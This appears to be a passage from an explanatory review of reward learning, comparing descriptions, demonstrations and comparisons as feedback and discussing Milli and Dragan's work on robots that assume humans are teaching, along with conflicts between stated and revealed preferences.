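| The machine will make many choices alone | Descriptions over instructions | Human experiment on what people say; simulation of what listeners gain |
| The teacher has little time or energy | Comparisons | Mostly argument |
| The lesson is a physical skill | Demonstrations, with gestures or words that point out what matters | Human experiments, with people as learners; argument for machines |

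Descriptions are the better choice for complex goals only if the machine can understand and use them. A language model can usually follow a description in its prompt but may not act on the same description after training on it. The evidence on complexity in people comes mainly from rules that sort objects into good and bad. Nobody knows whether descriptions would have as large an advantage for goals that involve many trade-offs between features.

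In the robot game, demonstrations were more robust and language was more precise, which suggests asking for a demonstration when the person and machine see different things. But a machine that understands ordinary language can sometimes fix this mismatch by adding the features that the user names, as FLEX does. A demonstration gives only indirect evidence that a feature is missing.

A machine gains more from a description when it will make more choices alone, as in the mushroom study. But the guides in that study planned for at most four choices, so the result applies only by analogy to a machine that acts alone for months.

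Effort is the condition with the weakest evidence. Hwang and colleagues note that comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations but convey at most one bit each, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, so learning one reward function can take thousands of them. In the study of the robot that named a feature, a demonstration took about 16 seconds. If it conveyed as much as three comparisons, as in the mug example, comparisons would save time only if each took less than about 5 seconds, which is barely enough to watch two paths. Comparisons may still be less tiring than moving a robot arm. A robot could divide the expected information from each request by the time or effort it takes, but Jeon and Larian and their colleagues only counted requests in their simulations.

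The stone-tool studies support teaching physical skills by showing, preferably with gestures or explanations. A reward learner that can practise has less need for demonstrations, because it can discover the movement for itself once it knows which results are good. Demonstrations are more useful when practice would be slow or dangerous, or when the user cares about the movement itself.

### When the person isn't teaching

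A learner can learn more from feedback if it assumes that the person is deliberately teaching. The main objection is that this assumption may be false. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this objection with a robot that is learning whether it may walk on the grass. The robot has already learned that the pavement is fine, and it sees someone take the pavement.

If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking to their destination is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. If it isn't allowed, they always take the pavement. A robot that starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the grass is allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement, would lower that probability to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or a third. But a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, so a robot that assumes it is watching a teacher would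 conclude that the grass is definitely forbidden, even if the person just happened to take the pavement.

The opposite mistake, treating a teacher as someone who is only doing the task, leaves the robot too uncertain. Milli and Dragan prove that a mistaken assumption of teaching leads to the worse outcome in any task where the person and robot share a goal. They compare four pairings, from best to worst:

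1. The person teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot doesn't assume it.
3. The person doesn't teach and the robot doesn't assume it.
4. The person doesn't teach and the robot assumes teaching.

The first pairing is at least as good as the second, and the third at least as good as the fourth, because the robot in the first and third pairings has the right model of the person and responds as well as possible. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching, by definition, helps a robot that doesn't expect it.

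This proves that not assuming teaching is safer in the worst case, but not that it is better on average. Suppose that when the person is teaching, the learner scores 100 if it assumes teaching and 70 if it doesn't, and that when the person isn't teaching, it scores 55 and 60. Assuming teaching then gains 30 points if the person is teaching and loses 5 if not, so it would score higher on average if more than one person in seven were teaching.

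The experimental evidence is more worrying than the proof. Milli and Dragan used data from the *Showing versus Doing* experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids with safe and dangerous colours. Half of the conditions asked people only to score points, and the other half asked them to teach as well. The robot had to infer which of eight reward functions was true. It did significantly worse when it wrongly assumed people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed they weren't. Even when people were trying to teach, assuming so gave the robot no advantage.

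One reason is that people differ. The teacher model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the robot that assumed people were teaching was still right 90% of the time and did better than the other robot. So real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

Milli and Dragan tried a mixed model, in which the robot estimates how much each person is teaching. It predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They show that a model can even predict actions better while inferring the reward function less accurately. This is because inference depends on how behaviour differs between reward functions, and a model can get those differences wrong while predicting common actions well.

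The assumption has worked better with language, as in Sumers and colleagues' live test of the pragmatic learner. In the mushroom simulations, though, it helped only with instructions. Language may have the advantage because someone who types advice to a learner is clearly trying to communicate, while someone who performs a task in front of a robot may not be.

Another reply is to make the assumption true. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach. A robot can do something similar by naming a feature when it asks for a demonstration, because this tells the person what the demonstration is for. The robot should still allow for people who ignore or misunderstand the request.

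### When words and actions disagree

What people say they value (their stated preferences) can differ from what their choices imply (their revealed preferences), which creates another problem for combining channels. For example, a user may say that the robot should keep well away from the laptop and then guide its arm right past it.

The simplest approach is to treat both the sentence and the demonstration as imperfect evidence. Suppose the robot starts with an even chance that the laptop matters, and that the sentence is nine times as likely if it does, while the demonstration is three times as likely if it doesn't. Together, these give odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the laptop matters. The robot could then ask about the laptop directly, which would help if the user had simply been concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

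This reply assumes that one reward function explains both the words and the actions. Sometimes, though, people really do want conflicting things, as when someone asks an assistant to help them eat less sugar and then keeps ordering cake. The formula could count the orders as evidence that the request was a mistake, or estimate a moderate liking for cake that matches neither the request nor the orders. More feedback might show the assistant that the person wants both, but someone still has to decide which wish it should serve.
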